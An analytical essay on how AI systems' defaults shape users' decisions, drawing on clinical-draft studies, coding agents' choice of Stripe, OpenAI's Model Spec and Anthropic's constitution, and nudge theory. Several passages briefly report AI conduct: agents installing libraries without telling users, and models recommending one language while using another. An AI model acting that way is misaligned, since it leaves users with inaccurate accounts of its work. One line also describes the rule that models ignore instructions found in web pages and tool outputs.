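Clinicians in real hospitals make much less use of AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York for ten months and found that they used 19.4 percent of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that use was low in hospital trials and that clinicians nearly always edited a draft before sending it. The way the software presented the choice may partly explain the low use. According to NYU's *New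 research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff using the New York system could start from the draft, start from scratch or reply in their usual way. A draft that the clinician has to select is probably a weaker default than one already in place.

When clinicians can choose which drafts to use, they reject many of the bad ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI checker to count errors and found that they fell from 0.69 per draft to 0.27 in the drafts clinicians used. But a larger share of the remaining errors involved clinical judgment, such as failing to tell a patient when to seek further help. The clinicians may have found it easier to spot a bad draft than to notice what was missing from an otherwise good one.

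The order of work may also matter. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample before seeing the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of a medically relevant threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38, about 7 percent of all assessments. That is far below the two thirds in the physicians' simulation, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments. Still, making an estimate first gives an expert something to compare the AI's answer with, which a physician who begins with a finished reply lacks. Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

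*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* supports the idea that AI has less influence when professionals do their own writing. In this randomised trial, some doctors had help from a chatbot before they saw patients. Their clinical notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors without it in history-taking, diagnosis and treatment. The chatbot may have informed these doctors, but it had no detectable effect on what they decided.

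### Four differences from a ticked box

A pre-ticked box on a pension form shows an employee one question and one answer, whereas AI output contains many answers without showing the questions. To override one of them, the user first has to realise that there was something to decide, which is hardest when the decision was to leave something out. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, says that catching an omission requires the reader to recognise what is missing instead of correcting what is there. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages in which AI drafts often skipped follow-up questions. Sending a reply with no questions means assuming that the doctor already knows enough to give advice, and a doctor could correct every sentence of the draft without noticing that assumption.

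An AI also produces its output for the case at hand, whereas every new employee at the company Madrian and Shea studied got the same 3 percent rate. In 13 of the 20 categories that Amplifying tested, Fable 5's usual choice changed with the type of project. To send email, for example, it mostly relied on an outside service in one web app but wrote its own code for a Python server that could send mail itself. This tailoring should make the default more likely to suit the user, and it gives the user a better reason to treat the default as advice than the employees had to trust the 3 percent rate. But economists could study and criticise that rate because thousands of people had received it, while a default that exists for one user in one conversation gets no such scrutiny.

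An AI can fit its answer to a case only as far as it knows the case. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some from AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the doctors' editing adapted them to local practice and patients' expectations, using knowledge the model did not have. A tenant who knows little about rents cannot adapt the assistant's letter in the same way.

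A ticked box gives no reasons, but AI output can, as when Claude Code described Stripe as the standard choice. A user who weighs those reasons is taking advice in Simon's sense, so an explanation could in principle return part of the decision to the user, but the evidence from medicine is discouraging. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study in which 457 clinicians made correct diagnoses less often, by 11.3 percentage points, when they had help from a systematically biased AI. Showing them image-based explanations of the AI's answers brought no significant improvement. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that explanations written by language models can influence whether clinicians accept an answer. An explanation helps only users who can check it, and those who rely on the AI because they lack expertise often can't. They also can't assume that the stated reasons match what the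 model does, since the models Twist and colleagues tested often recommended one programming language and used another.

An agent may also carry out a decision before the user hears of it. The user then has to undo work to override the decision, and how much depends partly on how the agent did the job. In about a third of the cases where Fable 5 wrote its own component, it named an outside product that could replace the component later, and it sometimes arranged the code so that the replacement would affect only one file. A developer who reads that note can reverse the decision easily. Switching is harder for the shop owner who discovers after six months that another payment company would have charged less, because customers are already paying through Stripe.

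## Who sets an AI system's defaults?

An employee at the company Madrian and Shea studied could have asked the benefits office why the default contribution rate was 3 percent, but the shop owner whose coding agent picked Stripe has nobody so obvious to ask. Several parties may have influenced the choice: the company that trained the model, the company that runs the product, the shop owner, Stripe, and the many programmers whose public code was in the model's training data.

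### The chain of setters

An AI system's defaults start with its training data. In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong looked for Claude Code's preferences in its system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The published extract names no products and only tells the agent to follow the existing code and use the libraries already in it. Ong concludes that in a new project, where there is no code to follow, the agent picks whatever was most common in its training data. Ong's evidence is that a newer model picked newly popular tools in place of older ones, such as Prisma. That explanation is plausible, but Ong counted the agent's picks and did not examine the training data. A later stage of training could have produced the same preferences.

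A model's developer chooses its training data. Frazier (2026) notes that a lab's choice of data or architecture can change what a model produces. The lab then trains the model further towards behaviour it has described in writing. Labs also advise programmers directly. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 suggests a set of tools for building web pages, and Ong observes that people copy such suggestions into templates and blog posts, which can then end up in later training data.

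The company that deploys the model can add its own instructions, which users may never see, and it decides what tools and access the agent has. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a cloud environment with certain programming languages and tools already installed and no network access while it works. Ong expects this setup to favour the preinstalled languages and tools, but has not tested it. If the shop owner had used a website builder instead of Claude Code, the company behind the builder could have instructed the model to offer only that company's payment service.

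Users can put instructions in the request or in a file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent reads before each task. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) describes other ways to influence an agent, including permission settings that make it pause for approval. Lulla and Zhang plan to test which of these change the libraries an agent picks, and whether the agent tells the user what it picked. An agent that builds a login system may install a password library without mentioning it, and a user who does not read the code may not learn of it until a security audit.

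Third parties write some of what the agent reads. Vercel, a web-hosting company, publishes more than 40 rules for coding agents, which developers can install with one command. Stripe and others publish documentation in formats that suit language models. A rules file in a popular project template guides agents in every project copied from it, so a project's owner may not have written the rules file in their own project.

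OpenAI (2025) gives web pages, quoted text and the output of other programs no authority by default, so its models should ignore any instructions they find there. A vendor can still influence the agent's choice without giving it instructions. If the agent has ten clear pages about Stripe and little about a rival, Stripe is easier for it to install correctly. In Simon's terms the vendor is giving advice, but the agent receives it and the owner may never see it.

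### What the companies let others change

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in a public document called the Model Spec. It announced the current edition, dated 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Every rule in the Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can change it. The levels below are from the October 2025 edition. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

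| Level of the rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the Spec |
| System | OpenAI, for a particular product or group of users |
| Developer | Companies that build on the model, by explicit instruction |
| User | Those companies and users, by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Those companies and users, explicitly or by implication |

Root rules are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the other rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A user can change a guideline by implication. In OpenAI's example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

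Objectivity is a user-level default and harder to change. Users can ask for a one-sided case, but according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. The rule protects users from gradual drift they never asked for, but it also means only people who know about the default can change it.

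The current Spec also covers requests that leave the main question open, like the tenant's. GPT can raise considerations the user may have overlooked, but OpenAI does not want it to treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that when a matter is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. A draft that accepts a rent increase without mentioning the alternative seems to break this rule.

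Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining reasons than on ranking rules. Anthropic keeps fixed rules, which it calls hard constraints, for a few high-stakes behaviours that Claude should never engage in. One example is giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Neither users nor the companies that deploy Claude can lift these constraints.

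Deploying companies can adjust much of the rest. *Claude's New Constitution*, an engineer's guide to the document, lists tone, length, the handling of explicit content on suitable platforms, and restrictions on subject, such as limiting Claude to programming. Claude should treat these companies' instructions like those of a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted employer". Users can also make adjustments within the limits the company sets.

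Whoever writes these documents also decides which defaults other people may change. In October 2026 OpenAI moved its rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change, although it may make little practical difference. At OpenAI any employee can propose changes, and a group from several departments approves them. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's constitution does not specify who must approve changes to it. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany reads the constitution as generally putting Anthropic's interests before those of users and the companies that deploy its models.

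OpenAI gives broad latitude to the companies that build on its models, partly because it trusts that those with overly restrictive rules will lose customers to competitors. But customers can only leave over rules they notice, and inattention kept many people on Bing in the search-engine experiment.

Written rules as general as these cannot settle which payment company a shop should use. OpenAI describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. It also acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Spec, because training can't cover every situation and sometimes teaches unwanted behaviour. Many of the choices an AI fills in are therefore probably defaults that no one at the company wrote down.

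### When the user's own material governs

An experiment from October 2026 shows how far a user's existing work can displace a model's preferences. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a small program for managing tasks and projects. Three of its files handled requests to create, update and list tasks, and three others did the same for projects. The researchers asked coding agents to add a function that retrieves a single task, but left a detail of the code open, such as whether the function should return the task's identifier as a number (1) or as text ("1"). Either version would pass the tests.

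Each of the six details had two acceptable options. Zhu and colleagues ran four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, 15 times on each detail, making 360 runs. They first removed the six existing files so that the agents had no examples. For each detail, all four models favoured the same option, and 359 of the 360 runs used it. When all six files were present and used the opposite option, 359 of 360 runs followed the files.

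In the runs with existing files, the request also asked the agent to follow the conventions of the existing code. The second result therefore shows that agents can work out from the files what such a general instruction means, but it doesn't show that they would follow those conventions without being asked. Many users will get this behaviour anyway because Claude Code's system prompt contains a similar instruction. In that case, the agent follows the user's code because Anthropic made that the default.

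Some of the user's files had much more influence than others. When one of the three task files used an option that the other files did not, 21 percent of runs adopted it. The figure rose to 49 percent with two task files and 96 percent with all three. When all three project files used the option and the task files did not, only 4 percent of runs adopted it. Influence also varied among the task files. In tests of how Claude Sonnet 4.6 named data fields, one example in the file that lists tasks led to adoption in 11 of 15 runs, while two examples in the other task files led to adoption in none. A programmer who has converted two of three files may reasonably think the new convention is established and still get the old one.

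Written rules were more reliable than sample code. Zhu and colleagues made all the existing files conflict with the option they wanted, then tested different kinds of guidance on two coding details. When a sentence stated the desired option and gave it priority over the existing code, the agent used that option in 59 of 60 runs. It did so in 38 runs when given sample code without the sentence, and in none without guidance. In four real open-source projects, adding a rule to the agent's instruction file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

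A user's own material therefore sets the default most reliably when it is consistent and close to the new work, and even then an explicit rule can override it. The shop owner who starts with an empty project has no such material, so the model's preference sets the default.

Existing code also doesn't always reflect the user's own decisions. Suppose an agent writes the first six files of a new program using its usual options, and the owner never looks at them. A different agent that later adds a seventh file will follow the first six. The first agent's preference has then become the project's convention, and a programmer who joins the project will probably assume that somebody chose it. Zhu and colleagues note that code records what earlier developers did but rarely why.

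The details in this experiment were small, and few owners would care whether an identifier is a number or text. It is not yet known whether existing work has the same influence on larger decisions, such as whether to use an outside payment company at all.

### Do the designers decide?

A common argument holds that the people who design an AI system are its real decision-makers, whatever the user clicks. It runs roughly as follows:

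1. The system's output settles the matter.
2. Users seldom change the output.
3. The designers could have made the output different.
4. Therefore the designers decide.

How much an output determines the outcome depends on the product. Stripe stays in the shop's code unless someone removes it, but a draft is not final until someone sends it, and the clinicians in New York left most of their drafts unused.

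The claim that users seldom change the output also holds only in some settings. Most employees kept a default pension contribution of 3 percent, but most abandoned the default when it was 12 percent. The share of developers who keep a coding agent's picks is unknown. Some people keep an output because they would have chosen it anyway, so the designers have not changed the result for them.

It is easier to show that designers could have changed the output. If one sentence from a user can reverse a model's choice in 59 of 60 runs, a company could presumably do the same with one sentence in its system prompt. But the company would first have to know about the preference. Designers could change almost any one of the vast number of details a model fills in, but they can't review them all.

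Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that anyone who could have changed an outcome and did not do so has decided it. That premise is much too strong. It would mean that the shop owner decided on Stripe by not naming a payment company, that Stripe did so by not publishing worse documentation, and that whoever wrote a popular template did so by not putting a rival's name in it.

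A more plausible premise also requires knowledge, so that a person decides an outcome if they know it depends on them and either choose it or leave it as it is. Designers clearly decide some defaults in this sense. People at OpenAI discussed objectivity, wrote a rule about it, and chose the level at which others could override it. People at Anthropic did much the same with the hard constraints.

There may have been no such decision for other defaults, which is the basis of the objection that nobody intended the preference. Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria director influenced what customers ate even before discovering that the order of the food mattered, but could decide to use that influence only after the discovery. Anthropic may have been similarly unaware of the preference for Stripe at first. Once Ong and Vikati had published their counts, anyone at the company could look it up, and the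 company could decide whether to leave it in place. A lack of intention therefore excuses designers only while they have no good way to find out about a preference.

If nobody chose the default, the user may lose control without anyone else gaining it. A shop owner who keeps the agent's choice of Stripe without thinking accepts the agent's authority in Simon's sense, but Anthropic doesn't gain that authority just by building the agent.

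Another objection is that the user keeps a veto. This is true, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a single sentence is usually enough to override a coding agent's choice. But a veto does not give the user full control of the output. A person who rejects Stripe still has to find out what else is available, and may just ask the agent for its next suggestion. Users also can't veto details they never notice. The veto therefore returns most of the decision to users who have a preference and know where to apply it, but very little to anyone else.

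Even when many parties contribute to a default, some can still count as its decision-maker, because they have much more control over it than others. Legal liability is a separate matter. A programmer whose code was one of millions of examples in the training data could not have changed the default. An informed user could have changed it for one project. The deploying company could have changed it for all its customers with one line, and the model's developer could have changed it for every product built on the model. The more people a party can affect by setting the default, and the more it knows about that default, the stronger the case that it made the decision.

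So the argument holds for defaults that designers wrote down, or know about and leave alone, as long as users keep them. For other defaults, it shows only that designers have the power to decide, which they may not have used.

### One default for millions of users

A default that changes only a small share of users' choices can still give whoever sets it a great deal of authority. Suppose a coding agent's default payment company gains 5 percentage points in its share of shops as a result. Almost every owner still uses the company they would have used anyway. But if two million owners use the agent, the default has moved 100,000 shops, and a new version of the model could move them to a different company. No individual owner has comparable influence over the market.

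Lulla and Zhang make a similar point about software libraries. An agent that favours certain libraries spreads their benefits and risks across many programs. Programmers can more easily read code that follows familiar conventions, and one security fix can repair thousands of programs. But a flaw in a popular library also reaches every program that uses it, and attackers who can predict which library an agent will pick know which names to imitate.

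When one default fails a person, the usual remedy is to use an alternative. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the alternatives fail in the same way. They use the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases where particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it by comparing how often all the systems fail the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently.

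Suppose three assistants each write an unsuitable letter for 10 percent of tenants. If their failures are independent, a tenant who consults all three gets three unsuitable letters in 0.1 percent of cases. If all three share a default, this happens in 10 percent of cases. Consulting a second assistant then offers no protection, and may make the tenant more confident in an unsuitable letter.

Bommasani and colleagues tested systems that make predictions about people, such as those used in fairness research. Systems that shared training data failed the same people more often. Sharing an underlying model had mixed results that depended on how developers had adapted it. These systems differed from today's assistants, but Zhu and colleagues' experiment suggests that assistants can converge too. When there was no existing code to follow, models from two competing companies favored the same option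 on all six details, so a user who disliked one of those defaults could not have avoided it by switching to the other company.

Defaults may also reinforce themselves. Ong suggests that agents recommend tools common in their training data, developers adopt those tools, and the resulting code enters the training data of later models. Ong has not measured the whole loop, and Prisma's fall from favour suggests that the loop does not always make a tool's lead permanent.

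Shared defaults can also change the situation in which people make their choices. When one tenant accepts a rent increase, the landlord gets a slightly higher rent. But if most tenants in a city use an assistant that drafts an acceptance unless told otherwise, landlords may learn that tenants rarely object and ask for more next time, even from tenants who write their own letters. None of the tenants who sent the drafts decided that landlords should ask for more, and they could not have prevented it by reading their drafts more carefully.

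*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) takes this kind of reasoning much further. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government step by step, without any AI system seizing power, because these institutions have served human interests partly because they depend on human work and participation. If AI replaces that participation, institutions come under less pressure to respond to people. Accepting defaults is one way people might come to take less part in decisions. But the experiments on defaults measure choices about code, drafts and savings, which are far removed from a loss of influence over whole institutions.

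## Can a default be neutral?

A company that does not want to decide for millions of users might look for a default that favours none of the options. The tenant's assistant could leave the page blank, pick one of two replies at random, or write whatever most tenants would send. Sunstein and Thaler think the search is largely futile, because any arrangement steers somebody. Many of their critics accept that every arrangement has effects, but deny that this justifies steering people on purpose.

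### The inevitability argument

According to Sunstein and Thaler, "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided" where defaults influence what people choose. Their argument has three steps:

1. Something has to happen if people do not choose.
2. Whatever happens will influence what some of them end up with.
3. So steering is unavoidable, and whoever sets the default may as well steer people towards what is good for them.

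The first step is close to true by definition, because once the tenant has pasted in the landlord's notice, the assistant has to return something, even if only a question or an empty page. An employer also makes a choice when it puts 0 percent of pay into a pension for an employee who states no preference, since, as Sunstein and Thaler observe, no law of nature sets that figure.

The second step is a factual claim, and their evidence for it includes car insurance as well as pensions. New Jersey's default policy was cheap and gave drivers no right to sue, while Pennsylvania's cost more and included the full right. Drivers in both states could switch. About 20 percent of New Jersey drivers bought the right to sue, and 75 percent of Pennsylvanians kept it.

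They also describe a study in which researchers, trying not to influence anyone, asked people the least and the most they would pay to reduce their risk of death or injury on the road. The questions started at £25 for some people and £75 for others, and the researchers hoped this would make little difference. But for one reduction in risk, people who started at £25 would pay at most £149, while those who started at £75 would pay at least £232. Any opening figure would presumably have had some effect.

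Sunstein and Thaler accept that defaults do not change everyone's choices. No employer could get most workers to save 99 percent of their pay by making that the default, and few people would eat asparagus ice cream just because it was the default flavour. The second step of the argument still holds, because it requires only that some people have weak preferences.

The third step's claim that steering is unavoidable follows from the earlier steps only if "steering" means having an effect. Paternalism, as Sunstein and Thaler define it, requires an aim, and a default set by coin toss influences choices without one. Paternalism in their sense is therefore avoidable, even though influence is not.

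The claim that one may as well steer people towards their own good is a value judgment, and it is most convincing when everyone wants the same thing. The University of Chicago once had to choose whether staff would pay for parking from pre-tax or after-tax income by default. It chose pre-tax, and probably no employee would have preferred to pay more tax. Tenants differ much more in what they want. A tenant who is moving out in two months, one who dreads a quarrel and one who cannot afford the new rent may each need a different letter.

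### Influence, intention and power

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is an Oxymoron* (2005), the law professor Gregory Mitchell argued that having to set a default does not justify setting it for paternalist ends. Whoever sets it could aim to protect people's liberty instead. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make a similar point in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5*. They argue that only choice architecture is inevitable, so one can ask how else to choose it. *Nudging for Equality* (Smith and McPherson, 2009) considers choice architecture that promotes liberty or equality rather than welfare.

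These aims could produce different letters for the tenant. An assistant designed to promote welfare might accept a modest increase because moving is expensive. One designed to protect liberty might ask the landlord for more time to keep the tenant's options open. One designed to promote equality might object to the increase because landlords usually have more money and better advice. The inevitability argument gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

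Some anti-paternalists want the default to follow people's own preferences. Sunstein and Thaler answer that if people's choices depend on the default, there may be no prior preference to follow. This is a good objection, but it also creates a problem for their own standard. In their book *Nudge*, they judge choices by a person's "purified" preferences, roughly those left after removing errors of reasoning. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, argues that this standard conflicts with the finding that people have no stable ranking of their options. Defaults get their influence from unstable preferences, so the evidence for the second step of the argument makes it harder to say what would count as beneficial in the third.

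Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) objected that many nudges rely on weaknesses such as inertia, whereas rational persuasion offers people reasons. They warned that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (quoted in Gingerich 2015, *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*). A defender could reply that inertia would have affected the person under whatever default happened to exist. Hausman and Welch respond that deliberately shaping someone's choices still "imposes the will of one agent on another" (quoted in Collins, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*).

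This distinction affects who holds authority. When a tenant overlooks the decision whether to accept the rent increase, control of that decision doesn't necessarily pass to anyone else. But if a designer wrote the default expecting the tenant to overlook it, the designer gains that control.

A cafeteria director who puts the salad first because it is easiest to refill there does not need customers to be inattentive, even if one might argue that no arrangement is innocent once the director knows that the order of the food matters. A useful test may be whether the default-setter would mind if everyone stopped to think. An employer who enrols staff in a good pension plan would probably be happy for them to read the documents, but a company whose revenue depends on forgotten subscriptions would not.

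Hausman and Welch admit that persuasion rarely relies on reasons alone, and that an argument may succeed because of the speaker's smile or air of authority. But they see a large difference in aim between giving someone reasons and bypassing their reasoning. An assistant that sets out the case for and against accepting the increase is acceptable by this test because it aims to give reasons, even if its confident prose is part of what persuades.

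However, good reasoning may not be enough protection. Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that nudging is compatible with reasoning well, and that this creates a separate worry about manipulation, because designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' own ends. Suppose a letting agency supplied the tenant's assistant and had it mention only reasons for accepting, all of them true and relevant. The tenant could reason faultlessly from them and still make the decision the agency wanted.

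Grüne-Yanoff (2012) argues in *Old wine in new casks* that libertarian paternalism limits freedom and fails to justify those limits in terms liberals can accept, because its ideas of welfare respect neither the subjectivity nor the plurality of people's values. Part of this concern is arbitrary power, meaning power that the people under it cannot effectively check. An opt-out lets an employee leave a pension plan but gives them no say over the default for everyone else.

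Private companies that set the defaults in automated systems may be even less accountable than officials. *The Devil Is in the Defaults* (Kerr, 2017), a review of a book by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, compares legal defaults with technological ones. A legal default applies when the parties have expressed no other intention, and courts and legislators regulate it to serve the public good. Kerr argues that only private actors have the power to change a technological default, and users can change a setting only if the system permits it. The danger is greatest when the default is opaque to the average user, as the assumptions in an AI's draft often are.

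Kerr's proposed remedy is legislation requiring technological defaults to maximise users' privacy. These defaults would not be neutral, because they openly favour privacy over convenience and over companies' interest in data. But a legislature would have to defend the choice in public, which answers the complaint about arbitrary power better than a company's promise to be neutral. People who care little about privacy would still get a default that suits other people better.

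Sunstein and Thaler's main replies to people who distrust planners are that planners have to choose something, that it is better for them to aim at people's welfare than at the opposite, and that an opt-out limits the damage from bad or self-interested plans. The opt-out protects anyone who notices a problem. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that it protects people less when they use "choice engines", Sunstein's term for AI systems that help people choose, because such a system can do someone's thinking and valuing so effectively that they never use their own judgment, even though they can reject every answer. This is a prediction about years of reliance, and the experiments on drafts and autocomplete cover much shorter periods.

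In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein also notes that people can hold libertarian paternalism as a presumption instead of a dogma, and he accepts some mandates and bans. The view is easier to defend as a presumption because it no longer has to be the only option, but it then needs evidence that particular defaults do people good.

### Five candidates for a neutral default

Someone had to create the existing arrangement, even if keeping it seems to favour nobody. Sunstein and Thaler quote the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, who point out that when the victim of a car accident bears the loss, it is because the state has given the other driver a right not to pay, not because God ordained it.

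The tenant's status quo is also unclear. A letter refusing the increase keeps the old rent but may put the tenancy at risk, while a letter accepting it keeps the tenancy but raises the rent. If the assistant writes nothing, the outcome depends on the lease and local law, and under some rules the increase takes effect if the tenant doesn't respond.

Sunstein and Thaler consider it a sensible presumption that the default should be what most people would choose, when planners know what that is. This approach fails when the majority's choice depends on the default. For such cases, they suggest using the default that fewer people opt out of. In their invented example, 10 percent of drivers opt out when the law presumes they are organ donors, and 30 percent opt in when it presumes they are not, so the presumption in favour of donation looks better.

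If nobody rejects an option just because it is the default, these figures mean that 30 percent of drivers would donate under either rule, 10 percent would refuse under either, and 60 percent would go along with whatever the law presumed. The method applies the three-to-one majority among people with firm views to a larger group who may have no view. That may be the best available guess, but it favours the majority's option over the minority's.

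A neutral default is also hard to set for rent. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, argues that no single price is the most efficient one for both parties to a contract, because the price only divides the gains between them. A default that copies the bargain they would have struck must therefore reflect their bargaining power. In a city with few empty flats, most tenants might accept a rent increase because they have nowhere else to go. An assistant that drafted acceptances by default for this reason would give the same advantage to landlords who would have backed down.

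A default can be chosen at random. Suppose an assistant drafts tenants' replies to a rent increase, and 70 percent of tenants accept the increase when the draft accepts it, while 30 percent accept when the draft objects. If the assistant tosses a coin to choose each tenant's draft, about half of them will accept. But 40 in every 100 tenants will still go along with whichever draft they get, and two tenants in identical positions may pay different rents because of the coin.

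Choosing a default at random makes more sense when the aim is to treat the options fairly. Some American states rotate the order of names on ballot papers so that no candidate always benefits from being first. A coding agent could similarly rotate payment companies, which would be fairer to Stripe's rivals but would do little to help a shop owner who needs the company with the lowest fees.

The assistant could suggest no option and show the tenant a blank page. This removes the suggestion that accepting is normal, but if the tenant writes nothing, the lease and the law again determine the outcome. Tenants who write slowly or don't know that they may object are the most likely to write nothing, so a blank page favours confident writers and landlords who benefit from silence.

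Requiring people to choose would avoid setting a default, but Sunstein and Thaler regard that requirement as partly paternalistic, since some people would rather not choose. It also affects the outcome. They report that when employers made employees decide whether to join a pension plan, more joined than under an opt-in rule and fewer than under automatic enrolment.

The assistant could also write two opposed drafts, one accepting the increase and one contesting it. This is considerably better than a single draft because it shows the tenant that there is a decision to make. The tenant may still lean towards whichever draft comes first or reads better. Both drafts may also share an assumption, such as that the notice is valid, or leave out an option, such as asking for repairs in exchange for a higher rent. Two drafts therefore give the tenant control only over the question that they answer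 differently.

In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea of a penalty default. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) explains that such a rule has a court fill a gap in a contract in a way that at least one party would dislike, which leads the parties to state their own terms and so reveal information to each other or to the court. American sales law, for example, generally supplies a reasonable price if a contract omits one but does not supply a missing quantity, so buyers and sellers have a strong reason to write the quantity down. Boardman notes that scholars disagree about which rules, if any, are really penalty defaults.

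A crude version for the tenant would be a draft that offers to pay twice the increase. Anyone who read it would object and say what they wanted. But many people send drafts without reading them closely, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation did. They wouldn't know about the threat, so it wouldn't prompt them to object, and they would incur the penalty.

A milder version would leave a gap in the letter, marked "accept or contest?", and would not send the letter until the tenant chose. A tenant who did not respond would then face a delay instead of losing money, unless a deadline was close. This elicits information that the tenant has and the assistant lacks, such as whether the tenant wants to stay, but it cannot elicit what the tenant does not know, such as whether the notice is lawful. It is also not entirely neutral, because it assumes that the tenant should settle this question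 personally.

### Three senses of neutral

People who call a default neutral may mean that it has no effect, that nobody intended its effect, or that it favours no particular view of what is good for people.

A default has no effect if the same share of people would choose each option whichever one was the default. This is rarely possible except among people who have firm preferences and know how to act on them. Even if every default steers people, though, some can distort their choices much less than others. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment on organ donation, the opt-out rule was nearly neutral when measured against what people said when asked, and the opt-in rule was far from neutral. Someone still has to decide whether to use people's answers as the benchmark and how to word the question.

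A default can more easily be neutral in intention than in effect, but neutral intention is worth less. The researchers who asked about road safety intended no effect and got a large one. Shop owners whose coding agent prefers Stripe receive the same code whether or not anyone intended that preference. Once the company behind the agent learns about the preference and leaves it in place, the default is no longer neutral even in intention.

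Whether a default can avoid favouring a view of the good depends on how strict a standard of neutrality it has to meet. Stone's *Democratic Defaults* describes accounts of contract law on which a default that fills a gap in a contract may serve other goals, provided it does not interfere with the parties' freedom to set their own terms. Many AI defaults could meet this condition, since users can usually change them. But a draft reply accepting a rent increase and one refusing it could both meet it, so the condition does not help an AI assistant choose between them.

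A stricter standard would require a default that people with different aims could all accept. The assistant could write a letter that acknowledges the notice, asks for the legal basis of the rent increase and promises an answer by a certain date. Tenants who mean to stay and tenants who mean to leave could both send it without committing themselves. The letter still puts caution ahead of speed, so it would be less suitable for a tenant who hoped to please the landlord by agreeing quickly. Other decisions cannot be postponed in this way. A pension plan with automatic enrolment needs a contribution rate, and every rate favours either spending now or spending later.

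## Is choosing not to choose a choice of one's own?

An employer can avoid setting a default pension contribution rate by requiring every new employee to choose one. In *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*, Sunstein (2014) argues that doing this for employees' own good is paternalistic if they would rather not choose, perhaps because they know little about pensions or have more urgent things to do in their first week. On this view, a tenant who tells an AI assistant to deal with the landlord may be exercising their freedom of choice, and the assistant may interfere with that freedom if it keeps asking what they want.

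### Delegating and failing to choose

Sunstein defines paternalism by its aim, much as he and Thaler did. Letting someone else decide is one of the choices a person can make, so an institution that overrides that choice for the person's own good is paternalistic under this definition. Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism".

He thinks the usual objections to paternalism apply here too. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that individuals know their own situation far better than anyone else. They may know that they understand little about pensions, or that they are too tired to choose well this week. Other critics of paternalism hold that people are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. Someone who faces many decisions may use that entitlement to concentrate on a few and hand over the rest.

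Sunstein's charge of paternalism fits a product that holds back a draft because its designers think people ought to make up their own minds. An assistant that asks whether the tenant means to stay in the flat, so that it knows which letter to write, is not paternalistic in this sense, because the question isn't meant to improve the tenant. Nor would the charge fit a developer that made users choose so that it could blame them for bad letters, since it would be overriding a wish not to choose for its own benefit.

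Sunstein separates choosing not to choose, which means choosing someone else to decide on one's behalf, from making no choice at all, which people may do because they procrastinate or want to keep their options open. A tenant who writes "you decide, I don't mind" has chosen not to choose, but one who leaves the landlord's notice in the inbox for three weeks has not. A tenant who sends an acceptance without noticing that there was anything to decide has not done so either, because people cannot hand over a decision they do not know about.

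Sunstein weakens this distinction by adding that, even when people have made no explicit choice, it may be reasonable to infer that they would rather not choose and would say so if asked. The inference may be correct and may be a good reason to supply a default, but it does not mean that they have delegated the decision. The default-setter usually makes the inference and gains authority from it. If the inference is wrong, the default-setter may never find out, because nobody asked people whether they wanted to choose.

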